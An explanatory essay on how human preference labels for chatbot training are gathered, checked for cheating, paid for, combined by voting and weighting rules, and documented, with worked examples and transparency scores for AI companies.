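Some employers also monitor workers' screens. Mercor's offer to one writer required her to install monitoring software. A worker whom New Scientist calls Bob described a tool at Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, that took screenshots of workers' desktops at random moments. Screenshots can reveal a chatbot open in another window but not one on a phone. They may also expose private messages or cast suspicion on someone who had a chatbot open for an unrelated reason.

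### Duplicate assignment

Giving the same items to several people exposes evaluators whose choices bear little relation to anyone else's. On pairs like the tick question, where 82% of labels favour one answer, ordinary evaluators agree with each other about 70% of the time. Someone who clicks at random agrees with them 50% of the time, and someone who always chooses the worse answer agrees only 18% of the time. With 100 shared items, the margin of error is roughly ten points, so both would stand out. A saboteur who picked the worse answer on only one item in ten would be hard to spot, because they would still agree with the others 65% of the time, which is within that margin.

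Duplicate tasks are a poor way to catch evaluators who use chatbots. Two people who consult the same model will agree with each other, and if enough of their colleagues do the same, honest evaluators' ratings will be the ones that stand out. One person may also receive several copies of the same task. The Kenyan annotator ran several accounts in several countries, and AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in accounts for AI training work, including accounts on Outlier. People who buy an account also avoid the entry test, because somebody else has already passed it.

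Low agreement also casts suspicion on people with minority opinions, so on its own it is no reason to dismiss anyone.

### Second review

A human reviewer can notice an explanation that does not fit the answer, or the same phrase in every comment. Reviewers on OpenAI's projects look for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and very fast work. They are instructed to judge the overall pattern instead of a single clue, which is sensible given the arithmetic above. But there is little to review when a label is only a click, and Alice's trick removes several of the clues. Reviewers may have cheated too. Bob used AI illicitly for training work before Outlier promoted him to a role catching others who did the same.

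Evaluators whose ordinary prose is formal or full of dashes risk being wrongly suspected. They may find it hard to defend themselves, because the reviewers' instructions forbid telling evaluators why they are under suspicion. This secrecy is meant to keep cheats from learning what to hide. A fairer procedure would keep the clues secret but have a second reviewer, who does not know the first one's verdict, ask the evaluator to talk through several recent choices.

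TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes spreadsheets in which Scale AI labelled some workers as cheating and listed others as "mistakenly banned". Memos and guidelines in the Google programme called for rejecting or removing contributors from whole countries, including Kenya and Pakistan. Such a rule excludes every honest worker in the country, while some of the spammers who had been caught returned by using software that hid their location.

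### Pay rules

People who use AI on Prolific almost never lose pay for it. Researchers approved 99.6% of AI-assisted submissions, about the same share as other submissions. Even where the instructions clearly prohibited AI, they paid for all 60 AI-assisted submissions that had a recorded payment decision.

Paying only for work that passes a check would discourage obvious spam but not cheating that the check misses, and honest workers would lose pay whenever the check wrongly flagged them. In the example with 10% cheats, an employer that withheld pay after a single flag would leave 45 honest people unpaid out of every 1,000 workers. According to the Australian research centre ADM+S, Chinese platforms and companies often pay only after the work has met their standards, so people can spend hours on tasks and earn nothing, whereas US platforms generally pay on submission.

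Pay rules also affect honest evaluators' choices. If payment depends on matching the majority, evaluators are safer guessing the popular answer than reporting their own judgment. Hourly pay encourages slow work but at least gives evaluators time to read, whereas pay per item encourages them to rush. A reasonable compromise is to pay for all submitted time, stop giving work to confirmed cheaters, and withhold pay only when the evidence is strong and the worker has had a chance to reply.

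### Would better conditions improve the ratings?

In a survey of 160 US data workers by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, which also included 15 in-depth interviews, workers complained of unclear evaluation metrics as well as the time pressure and poor training described earlier. Median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. Two thirds of the workers spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% were paid for such time. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* reports that some of Outlier's British advertisements offered less than the minimum wage of £12.21 an hour, with lower rates or no pay for the initial training.

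Insecure work may also encourage people to rate when they are tired. The writer Mercor monitored lost her first project without warning, days after starting it. When the company offered her another, rating chatbot conversations, she joined the introductory call on a Sunday evening and kept working until she had to sleep.

Some of these conditions seem almost certain to harm ratings. People who are short of time have to skim, and people who don't know how their work is judged may concentrate on whatever seems least likely to get them removed. AWU-CWA and TechEquity conclude that workers' lack of control makes AI systems riskier. But their survey records workers' opinions of their conditions, so it can't show how accurate the ratings were or how much more time would have improved them.

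Higher pay alone may not stop people from using AI. 科技迷M describes an advertisement for copywriting work through Mercor that offered from $45 an hour, three times the survey's median, yet Mercor still removes people for using AI. Sehgal and colleagues found that AI help on Prolific was more common on better-paid tasks, even after allowing for task length. Better-paid tasks may also be harder or involve more writing, so this doesn't show that good pay causes cheating.

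An experiment could settle much of this at modest cost. A developer could randomly give half of its evaluators twice as long per item at the same hourly rate, and give half of each group paid training with a clear explanation of how it scores their work. All the evaluators would then judge the same pairs, including some whose answers experts had checked in advance. If the extra time or training led to fewer errors, the developer could compare the cost of providing it with the cost of catching and replacing bad labels.

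## Combining and weighting conflicting ratings

Even honest, careful evaluators disagree about many answers. An aggregation rule combines their ratings into one training signal, and two reasonable rules can produce opposite signals from the same ratings.

### Votes and averages

A majority vote gives each pair of answers a single winner. It works well when a question has a right answer and people err independently. If each evaluator is right 60% of the time, a majority vote among five is right 68% of the time, and one among 25 is right 85% of the time.

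Majority voting discards the margin. If six evaluators in ten prefer the brisk answer about the tick and four prefer the reassuring one, the training data after the vote look the same as if all ten had chosen the brisk answer. A developer who keeps all ten labels instead gets a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, which is a mild preference.

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* compared these options by training models on ratings of toxicity. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. Some of that benefit may come from having more labels, since the 5,475 ratings covered only 1,761 answers and a vote leaves at most one label per answer. The benefit may also depend on the topic, since all the prompts concerned gender, where a minority may notice harm that others miss.

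Developers who collect scores can average them, but the average may match nobody's opinion. If six people give a brisk answer 9 out of 10 and four give it 1, its average is 5.8, and it loses to a bland answer that everyone scores 6. Averaging also rewards exaggeration. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which two evaluators score an answer 6 and a third thinks it deserves 3. If the third reports 0 instead, the average falls from 5 to 4. The median is 6 either way, so the third evaluator gains nothing by exaggerating. But the median can hide disagreement. The brisk answer's median is 9, even though four people scored it 1.

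### Giving reliable evaluators more weight

If evaluators make independent mistakes and each is right with probability p, the most accurate vote gives each person the weight

w = ln(p / (1 − p))

An evaluator who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, and one who guesses gets 0. Five evaluators at 60% have a combined weight of 2.03, so the one at 90% outvotes them all. When that evaluator disagrees with all five, they are right only 54% of the time. The weighted vote of these six always follows the best evaluator, so it is right 90% of the time, compared with 77% for an ordinary vote with ties settled by a coin toss. A sixth evaluator at 60% would raise the others' total to 2.43, enough to overrule the best evaluator when all six disagree with them.

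Check items can supply each person's p. Without them, a developer can use a method that the statisticians Dawid and Skene published in 1979, which estimates the evaluators' accuracy and the right labels together:

1. Guess the right label for every item, usually by majority vote.
2. Compare each evaluator's labels with the guesses, and estimate how often that person makes each kind of mistake.
3. Recalculate the probability of each possible label, giving more weight to people who seem accurate.
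4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

This can work without an answer key because evaluators' accuracies affect how often they agree. Suppose Ana is right 90% of the time, and Ben and Carla are each right 60% of the time. Ana will agree with each of the others 58% of the time, and Ben and Carla will agree with each other 52% of the time. If everyone does better than chance and errs independently, no other set of accuracies produces those three rates. The first pass estimates Ana's accuracy at 82% and the others' at 76%, and with enough shared items, later passes should settle near the true figures.

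*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) tested the method in a simulation where the correct labels were known. The method beat majority voting by six to seven percentage points. A simpler rule, which raised people's weights whenever they agreed with the consensus, barely beat majority voting. With three votes per item, this rule gave even simulated saboteurs close to the maximum weight, probably because each saboteur cast a third of the votes that formed the consensus used to score them.

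### When weighting becomes a transfer of power

No answer key can establish whether a worried user should get a brisk reply or a reassuring one, so here p measures how often an evaluator agrees with whoever defined "right". If the developer's own choices serve as the key, the evaluator who matches them 90% of the time holds 52% of the weight in the group of six and decides every dispute about tone. The same weighting that made the group more accurate on facts lets one person overrule five others whose preferences are just as legitimate.

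Dawid and Skene's method needs no answer key, but it can disadvantage a consistent minority even more. Suppose the same six people always choose the brisk answer and the same four always choose the reassuring one. Starting from the majority's choices, the method would rate the four as wrong every time. The formula gives a negative weight to anyone whose estimated accuracy is below 50%, so their votes for the reassuring answer would count as evidence for the brisk one.

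The damage can spread to factual questions if the developer gives each evaluator a single weight for all types of question. An evaluator who is right on 90% of factual items, but always in the minority on an equal number of items about tone, matches the consensus 45% of the time overall. That evaluator gets a weight of −0.20, when their accuracy on factual items alone would justify 2.20.

Voting theorists call a rule anonymous if it treats all voters alike. Conitzer and colleagues point out that giving some evaluators' ratings more weight than others' breaks this principle. They accept that experience might justify doing so, and they leave open whether democratic norms should apply to training AI.

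How to combine conflicting ratings depends on the evaluators' role, according to Coyne (2026) in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. Evaluators may extend the designers' own judgments to new cases, provide evidence, or exercise authority as representatives of the public. If they provide evidence about facts, well-informed evaluators deserve more weight, but if the evidence is about community standards, the aim is to measure the spread of opinion, so a percentage is better than a single verdict. Authority requires a random or representative group and a developer that agrees to be bound by its decisions, which Coyne notes developers seldom do explicitly.

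Coyne recommends choosing a method separately for each quality that evaluators judge. Nurses' votes could then count for more on whether petroleum jelly works, but not on tone.

### Reliability weighting on real preference data

In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) applied Dawid and Skene's approach to ratings of chatbot answers. They estimated how often each evaluator would choose answer A, answer B or a tie, given each of those three as the true preference. They used these estimates to decide whether each pair had a winner or was a tie, and dropped the ties. Training then gave more weight to pairs on which reliable evaluators agreed. If the evaluators were equally reliable, a pair that split them three to two counted a little under 60% as much as a unanimous one.

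The researchers used 10,461 MultiPref comparisons made by 227 people and 11,824 pairs from HelpSteer2. They trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, using DPO and two similar methods, SimPO and IPO. They compared the models' answers with those of older GPT-4 models. Reliability weighting raised 32 of the 36 win rates, and 15 of those increases were statistically significant. With DPO on MultiPref, the Llama model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, rose from 43.7% to 46.6%.

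Ten of the 15 significant gains occurred with SimPO, which had performed poorly on some of the data. On HelpSteer2, training with SimPO lowered the Llama model's Arena-Hard win rate from 36.9% to 6.1%. Reliability weighting raised it only to 26.1%, so skipping this training would have given a better result.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from identifying which evaluators to trust. The method classed 29% of MultiPref pairs as ties, against 12% under a simple vote, and so removed many disputed pairs from training. When Huang and colleagues instead removed the pairs on which evaluators had reported the least confidence, they got about half of the DPO gain on Arena-Hard. A closer comparison would remove the same number of pairs with split votes and leave everything else unchanged.

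The HelpSteer2 results have a more basic weakness, because that dataset does not identify its evaluators. Huang and colleagues used each rating's position in the list as a stand-in, so the third rating on every item was assigned to "evaluator 3", even though different people may have given those ratings. The researchers point out that scoring patterns differed across the six positions and that estimated reliabilities ranged from 0.48 to 0.70. But positions could differ for other reasons, for instance if the later ones were filled only on difficult items. The HelpSteer2 gains therefore can't show that the method identified the reliable evaluators.

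Neither dataset separates fact from taste. All the labels concerned helpfulness, and the method assumes that each pair of answers has one true preference. Huang and colleagues describe this assumption as a statistical device rather than a claim that one answer is objectively correct, but it still reduces the influence of people with unusual tastes. Reducing some evaluators' influence can change the results considerably. When Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out evaluators they considered inconsistent, 18.6% of the majority verdicts on harm changed.

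### How much wrong labels harm the model

Better aggregation can improve a model only by as much as bad labels had degraded it. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) found that additional errors do more damage when the error rate is already high. Below a 30% error rate, a ten-point increase in errors lowered the trained model's win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped when 45% of labels were wrong.

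*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) flipped labels in Anthropic's early helpfulness data and measured how often the trained system beat the model it started from, as judged by GPT-5. The first column still contains the data's original errors.

| Model and training | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, reward model | 80.0% | 78.3% | 69.7% |
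| Qwen 1.7B, reward model | 63.4% | 55.5% | 43.9% |
| Llama 3B, DPO | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% |
| Llama 3B, DPO with noise correction | 90.8% | 90.4% | 85.6% |

The smaller reward model degraded much more, as in Wu's experiment. The correction in the last row uses the same principle as the flip-rate correction in the tick example. The paper recommends assuming a high error rate when the true one is unknown, because its theory predicts no harm from guessing too high. That is safe only if each pair has one right answer. If 60% of people sincerely prefer the brisk answer and the developer assumes that 40% of labels are flipped, the corrected share is (0.60 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.80), or 100%, so the correction would make a real disagreement look unanimous.

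Tests with random errors are also a poor guide to the effects of bias. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found that a reward model's accuracy fell from 80.4% with a quarter of the labels replaced by random ones to 75.7% with half replaced, while systematically shifted ratings made almost no difference. But such shifts don't change the order of the answers, whereas a shared preference for long answers does.

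Results for RLHF may not apply to training with automatic checks. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found no safe level of error in that setting, and measurable losses at error rates of 20% to 30%.

### How one reward hides opposed groups

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies the effects of "hidden context", meaning anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input. The most obvious case is the evaluator's identity. In the paper's example, a college-admissions chatbot learns from users who mostly have high incomes and don't want to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for poorer students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which slightly pleases the majority but seriously harms the students who need the money.

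A 60–40 split in the labels can come from two different populations. In one, everybody slightly prefers the brisk answer and chooses it 60% of the time. In the other, 60% of people always choose it and 40% never do. The reward gap is 0.41 in both. With β = 0.1, ideal tuning multiplies the odds of the brisk answer by about 58, so a model that gave each answer half the time before tuning gives the brisk one 98% of the time afterward. That suits the first population well enough, but in the second it gives 40% of people the answer they like less almost every time.

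Asking each person twice would distinguish the two populations, because people in the first would repeat their choice 52% of the time, while people in the second would always repeat it. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) survey later work in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* and describe related results. One comparison per person cannot distinguish indifference from an even split between strong opposing views, but under certain conditions two comparisons per person can identify all the groups and their preferences.

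With more than two answers, the reward can even contradict the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard reward learning ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats each of the others. The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model free to give each answer any score. Add a clumsier version of the reassuring answer to the example:

| Share of evaluators | First choice | Second | Third |
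|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Brisk | Reassuring | Clumsy |
| 40% | Reassuring | Clumsy | Brisk |

The brisk answer beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its Borda count is 0.6. The reassuring answer beats the brisk one 40% of the time and the clumsy one every time, so its count is 0.7. If evaluators compare all three pairs equally often, the reward model scores the reassuring answer about 0.3 above the brisk one, although 60% of people prefer the brisk answer. Removing the clumsy answer, which nobody ranks first, gives the brisk one the highest score.

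The 60% majority could also make the brisk answer win by falsely claiming to prefer the clumsy answer to the reassuring one, which would lower the reassuring answer's count to 0.4. A developer could instead replace each pair's labels with the majority's choice before training. Halpern and colleagues point out that many prominent projects do this, which in effect ranks answers by the number of head-to-head comparisons they win. The brisk answer wins under that rule, and the minority's views disappear from the data.

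Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range is a sign that people may be judging by different standards. They tested the model on data that mixed ratings of helpfulness with ratings of harmlessness, without labels to distinguish them. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher on 25.1% of prompts designed to get around safety training. Judging answers by the low end of their range cut this to 13.4% with one version of the method and 20.3% with the other, while accuracy on helpfulness fell by about two points. This is a good result, but the missing information was whether each evaluator had rated helpfulness or harmlessness, which a developer can simply record. They did not look for hidden groups of people who judge differently, which are harder to find.

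### Choosing a rule openly

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision. Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should use it to choose their aggregation rules, since they are applying a rule whether or not they have chosen one. They illustrate the stakes with 23 voters ranking three options:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
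| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

C wins under Borda count. A wins under instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first-place votes and transfers those votes. B wins under ranked pairs, which uses head-to-head majorities. Here the majorities form a cycle (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A), so ranked pairs discards the narrowest one, A's 12–11 win over B.

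In their main proposal, several people rank the answers to each prompt, a published rule combines the rankings, and the reward model learns from the combined ranking. Alternatively, a model could learn to predict how different kinds of evaluators would rate an answer. The developer would then simulate a representative population and combine its predicted ratings. This second approach needs fewer labels per prompt, but the outcome depends on how well the model predicts the ratings of people who never saw the answer.

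Social choice theory doesn't settle which rule a developer should use to combine ratings. Its founding result, Arrow's theorem, shows that with three or more options, no way of combining rankings satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions unless one person dictates the outcome. But if the developer states its rule explicitly, outsiders at least have something specific to object to.

A trained model may also fail to follow a good rule for combining ratings. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple type of reward model can rank answer B above answer A even when every evaluator prefers A. Such a model scores all answers with one set of parameters, so fitting the other comparisons can reverse the order of this pair. The proof constructs special cases and does not show how often this happens in practice. Still, a developer should check whether the trained model follows the rule,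 for example by testing it on pairs where all evaluators agreed.

The labeling budget also matters. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) found that when labels were almost unlimited, a method combining two voting rules ranked answers better than random comparisons did. On a tight budget, a method that chose the most informative pairs did better.

Nash learning from human feedback, a later alternative to scoring each answer, trains a model to produce answers that do as well as possible in head-to-head votes against any rival model's answers. If the majority preferences form a cycle, the model gives a mixture of answers. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that, when people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, no method using such comparisons can guarantee a smaller worst-case loss of average benefit to evaluators. But Nash learning does not protect minorities.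 In the tick example, the brisk answer beats both others, so without a penalty for moving away from its starting behaviour, the model would always give that answer.

### Keeping the whole range of views

A developer can also keep the conflicting labels and decide later how to use them. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) found that models trained on the full spread of annotators' labels predicted that spread substantially better than models trained on majority votes. Training on one randomly drawn annotator's label at a time worked about as well as training on the exact percentages.

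A developer who predicts that 60% of users will prefer a brisk answer and 40% a reassuring one must still decide what the chatbot should say. If it gives the two answers in those proportions, users get the one they prefer 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Always giving the brisk answer would satisfy 60% of users, but those who want reassurance would never get it. Asking users which they prefer would do better than either policy, and so might a single reply that gives the steps first and then a sentence of comfort.

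Halpern and colleagues describe systems that train several reward models for different groups, or adapt one to each user. They also warn that personalisation can reinforce what people already believe. Personalising tone may be harmless, but factual answers, such as whether petroleum jelly removes ticks, should be the same for every user. Most of these ideas still need testing. According to *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026), many researchers have measured how far models are from the range of human values, but few have tried to train a model to match it.

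### Replacing some evaluators with AI judges

AI judges are cheap enough to label every pair, which gives developers a reason to use them in place of some human evaluators. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a way to decide when this is justified. The AI judge and at least three people label the same 50 to 100 items. The test then estimates how often the AI's label is at least as good as a randomly chosen person's, judged, for instance, by how close each is to the majority. It also makes some allowance for the AI's lower cost.

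For nine of the ten datasets, at least one AI judge passed. But the researchers tried six models and four ways of prompting them, so a developer who picks one combination in advance is less likely to succeed. The models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, are also long out of date, and current ones may well do better.

Passing the test means that the AI's ratings agree with this group's, which doesn't make them right. An AI judge that shares the group's preference for confident errors would pass easily. On questions of value, the test can favour an AI over a human evaluator because the AI never expresses a minority view. If people split 60–40 over tone, an AI that always picks the brisk answer matches a random evaluator 60% of the time, while another person would match only 52% of the time. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified test for subjective tasks that accounts for minority opinions,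 and a developer should use it whenever the labels involve taste.

Consistency is no substitute for such a test. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two AI judges score 300 answers three times each, from 0 to 100, and compared their scores with the average of nine people's scores. Llama 3 8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5 7B did so for 92.3%. Yet their correlations with the human scores were only 0.275 and 0.340, respectively. Llama's scores were also 23 points too high on average.

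Both judges are small, old models, and a tiny version of GPT-2 wrote the answers, so a current judge would probably track human scores much better. The nine people also agreed far more closely than evaluators usually do, with an average correlation of 0.967. But the warning applies to any model. A developer who mistook Llama's 97% consistency for 97% accuracy would give it a weight of about 3.5, well above the 2.20 for the best human in the earlier example.

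Using several AI judges can cause further trouble if they make the same mistakes. Tiwari's two judges correlated with each other at 0.531, more than either did with the human raters. If a developer adds three AI judges to a panel of two humans, and the three always agree, they form the majority on every item. Dawid and Skene's method would then start by rating the AI judges perfect and counting every human objection as an error. A developer should count such judges as a single vote and keep sending a random sample of items to people whose labels the AI judges cannot outvote.

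## Documenting who the evaluators were and how they worked

A finished preference dataset may contain only prompts, answers and the evaluators' choices. Someone who trains a model on it can't tell whether the evaluators were nurses or students, whether they had time to read the answers, or how many disputed pairs the developer discarded. Users of the dataset need a written record of these details, but few leading developers publish one.

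### A model record

The table below fills in such a record for an invented dataset of 10,000 pairs of answers to everyday health questions.

| Item | Entry | What a reader can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | One supplier; 150 people passed a test of agreement with the developer's staff | The labels may lean towards the staff's tastes |
| Exclusions | The developer dismissed 30 of the 150 for low agreement and deleted their labels | Some of the 30 may have held minority views |
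| Demographics and languages | 120 people in two countries; two are over 60; English is the first language of 11 | Older users have almost no say |
| Labels per person | 12 people gave half the labels | The demographics of all 120 describe the data poorly |
| Expertise | Four nurses gave 300 of the 12,000 labels | Laypeople did nearly all the checking of medical claims |
| Pay and time | $0.15 a pair; the median pair has 500 words and took 70 seconds | About $7.70 an hour, at a pace too fast for careful reading |
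| Instructions | Version 1, "choose the more helpful answer", for 6,500 pairs; version 2, "an unsafe answer always loses", for 3,500 | The same click can mean two different things |
| Format | Two buttons, with no tie or "can't judge"; random order | Indifference and ignorance look like preferences |
| Ratings per pair | One for 9,000 pairs, three for 1,000 | Disagreement is visible in only a tenth of the pairs |
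| Self-consistency | 81% on 240 repeats | Accurate to five points for the group, but two repeats each are too few to judge anyone |
| Agreement | 74% on the pairs with three ratings | See the next row |
| Items dropped | 400 pairs on which three evaluators split two to one | Agreement was 62% before the deletion |
| Aggregation | Majority vote | A 2–1 result counts the same as 3–0 |
| AI assistance | Forbidden, but nobody checked | An unknown share of labels may come from a chatbot |

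Dropping the items made the evaluators appear to agree more than they did. Three people originally rated 1,400 pairs; they were unanimous on 610 and split on 790. The developer deleted 400 of the split pairs before calculating agreement, which raised it from 62% to 74%. A reader who applied the earlier formula for separating slips from settled differences to the published 74%, with self-consistency at 81%, would estimate that evaluators' settled opinions match 89% of the time. The original 62% gives an estimate of 70%.

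The deletion also left most of the disputes in place. If the other 9,000 pairs are similar, three evaluators would have split on about 5,000 of them. But only one person rated each, so no disagreement could show up, and they all stayed in the training data.

The developer could make the dataset far more useful by adding a random evaluator ID and the version of the instructions to every label. Readers could then calculate most of the figures in the table themselves and investigate questions the developer had not thought of, such as whether the 12 busiest evaluators prefer longer answers than everyone else.

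### What earlier proposals ask for

Researchers proposed records like this before RLHF was used to train chatbots. Bender and Friedman (2018), in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, ask anyone who publishes a language dataset to describe the annotators' age, gender, ethnicity, native language, socioeconomic status and relevant training. They also ask for the same facts about the people who wrote the annotation guidelines, which is sensible because those people can influence every label even if they don't label anything themselves.

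*Datasheets for Datasets*, by Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), asks about every stage of a dataset, from why it was created to how it is maintained. Its main question about workers is who collected the data and how much they were paid. It also asks how the data were cleaned and labelled, and whether the unprocessed data still exist. For the invented dataset, an honest answer to that last question would lead readers to the 400 deleted pairs.

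Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) cover the rating task in much more detail in *CrowdWorkSheets*. They ask for the exact instructions and how the team checked that annotators understood them. They also ask which parts of the task are subjective, whether the annotators include people whom the finished system will affect, and how individual answers relate to the final labels. A developer that took majority votes, for example, would have to explain what happened to the minority's answers.

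These three proposals apply to many kinds of data. Casper and colleagues wrote their disclosure list specifically for RLHF and tied each item to a risk. They want developers to explain:

- how they selected and trained evaluators, who might be malicious, unrepresentative or unable to do the task
- how they chose the examples to rate, and how they guarded against deliberate corruption if the examples came from a public app
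- what form the feedback took, since a bare choice between two answers carries little information
- how they checked quality and agreement
- how the reward model treats disagreement, for instance as noise

The last item is easy to overlook because it belongs to the training code and not to the rating task, but it determines whether a 60–40 split in the labels counts as a difference of opinion or as a mistake to correct. The list leaves out pay, repeat tests and deleted items, so a developer could answer every question on it truthfully and still publish the 74% figure.

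### One good record and one poor one

PRISM, the dataset of 1,500 people's conversations with 21 models, comes close to the ideal record. Kirk and colleagues published a data statement with the ratings and explained how they recruited participants and why they gave them no guidelines. Each rating is linked to a pseudonymous participant and to that person's survey answers about their background and how an AI should behave.

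Ghafouri and colleagues needed those links to look for people who gave the same answer different scores. The documentation also lets readers question their conclusions, because it describes the rating screen, whose layout may explain some of the contradictory scores. PRISM's main gap is that it has no planned repeats, so researchers can't calculate a self-consistency rate from it, despite its very full record.

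Anthropic's early helpfulness and harmlessness data, one of the most widely used preference datasets, is much harder to check. Each comparison in the public files pairs a chosen conversation with a rejected one, but the files omit evaluator IDs and the strength of preference that evaluators recorded. Researchers can still study which answers evaluators chose, as Sharma and colleagues did to measure how much evaluators favored answers that agreed with the user, but they can't tell whether that preference came from most evaluators or from a few very active ones.

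The accompanying paper reports an agreement rate and, according to Casper and colleagues, shows that 68% of the people Anthropic hired were White, compared with 82% of the initial pool. But nobody can connect these overall figures to individual labels. Without identifiers, researchers may also resort to weak substitutes, such as the rating positions that Huang and colleagues used for HelpSteer2.

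### What companies disclose

Researchers at Stanford and several other universities run the broadest survey of company practice, an annual index. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of disclosure about their main models, with one point for each. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025.

The 17-point drop greatly overstates how much less open companies became. Only nine of the 100 criteria stayed the same, the researchers made several others stricter, and the list of companies changed. Among the nine companies that appear in both years, the average fell by only five or six points, because large gains at IBM and Writer offset much of the decline at Meta, Mistral and OpenAI. Lower participation is another sign of retreat, however. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports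 that 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to write a report about themselves, compared with 74% the year before.

Three of the 12 criteria on how companies acquire data concern the people who produce training data, including evaluators. A company earns points for naming its main sources of new human-generated data, publishing the instructions it gives them, and describing workers' pay, location and protections.

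| Company | Total, out of 100 | Data acquisition, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 12 |
| Writer | 72 | 7 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 11 |
| Anthropic | 46 | 3 |
| Google | 41 | 4 |
| Amazon | 39 | 2 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 2 |
| Meta | 31 | 4 |
| Alibaba | 26 | 2 |
| Mistral | 18 | 0 |
| Midjourney | 14 | 0 |
| xAI | 14 | 0 |

On the three criteria about human workers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral, Midjourney and xAI scored zero. IBM got all three points, and AI21 Labs got at least two. Alibaba, Amazon and DeepSeek can't have earned more than two each, because that is their total for the whole group of criteria. Meta disclosed its instructions for creating data in an earlier edition but not for Llama 4.

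IBM's perfect score contains no information about evaluators. In Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, the company says "We did not acquire net new human-generated data" and marks the questions about instructions and working conditions as not applicable. This answer is useful if true, and the scoring rules allow it. But IBM also lists a company called Scale, presumably the data supplier Scale AI, among those from which it licenses existing data, and it generated further training data with other companies' models, including Mistral's Mixtral. People may well have rated answers when the licensed data was produced or when those models were trained, and the three points IBM received don't show who they were.

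Anthropic also scored zero, but it did disclose some information. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes the company as saying that its human-generated data comes from internal teams and various outside suppliers, and that further details are proprietary. Anthropic also describes what crowd workers do (choosing between answers, evaluating safety and trying to provoke bad behaviour) and publishes wellbeing standards for the companies that employ them. It lost the point for working conditions because it gave no pay figures, and the point for instructions because outsiders can't tell whether evaluators still use those described in its older research papers. An undated guide is of limited value for the same reason.

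OpenAI wrote its own report, and Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* records "Not disclosed" for all three criteria. Three years earlier, the InstructGPT researchers had published their evaluators' screening test, agreement rates and demographic survey, along with the labelling instructions.

A developer could get full marks on these three criteria and still leave most of the model record blank. None of them covers how many people rated each item, how often they agreed, or what the developer deleted. The Index was meant to measure openness about labour conditions, not the quality of ratings. That openness is worth having for the workers' sake, and it gives some clues about haste and fatigue.

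Wan and colleagues disclose more about their own ratings than any of the low-scoring companies discloses about its evaluators. They report that two team members independently scored each of the 1,300 combinations of company and criterion, agreed on 89.4%, and settled the other 138 by discussion. Companies could then reply, and their replies raised the average score by 9.71 points.

System cards, the documents that developers publish about a new model's training and testing, add very little information about evaluators. For its o3 model, OpenAI listed among its sources "information that our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate". Anthropic mentioned "data-labeling services and paid contractors" in the card for Claude 4. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, Anthropic described a proprietary mix that includes "public and private datasets" and synthetic data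 from other models. The Claude 4 wording at least confirms that paid people contributed, whereas readers can't tell from the phrase "private datasets" whether those datasets include contractors' preference labels, or how many contractors supplied them.

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, 2025) already listed data labour among the areas where most developers had stayed opaque from one edition to the next. Part of the reason may be that few customers ask. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses earned about five times as many points as the rest for disclosures about data, computing power and other resources. Wan and colleagues suggest that business buyers want to know more about how a model was made because they take on some of its risks. Someone using a free chatbot has much less power to demand this information.

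### Objections to publishing a record

Evaluators have a right to privacy, and a detailed record can identify them. In the invented dataset, if one of the two people over 60 is also one of the four nurses, her colleagues could work out who she is and perhaps which answers she chose. Reporting only groups of ten or more would prevent this. The random evaluator numbers can stay, because readers can use them to measure self-consistency without knowing anyone's age. The numbers are riskier when evaluators write their own prompts, since people mention their jobs, illnesses and families. A developer could leave those prompts out of the public version, but the ratings would then be harder to interpret.

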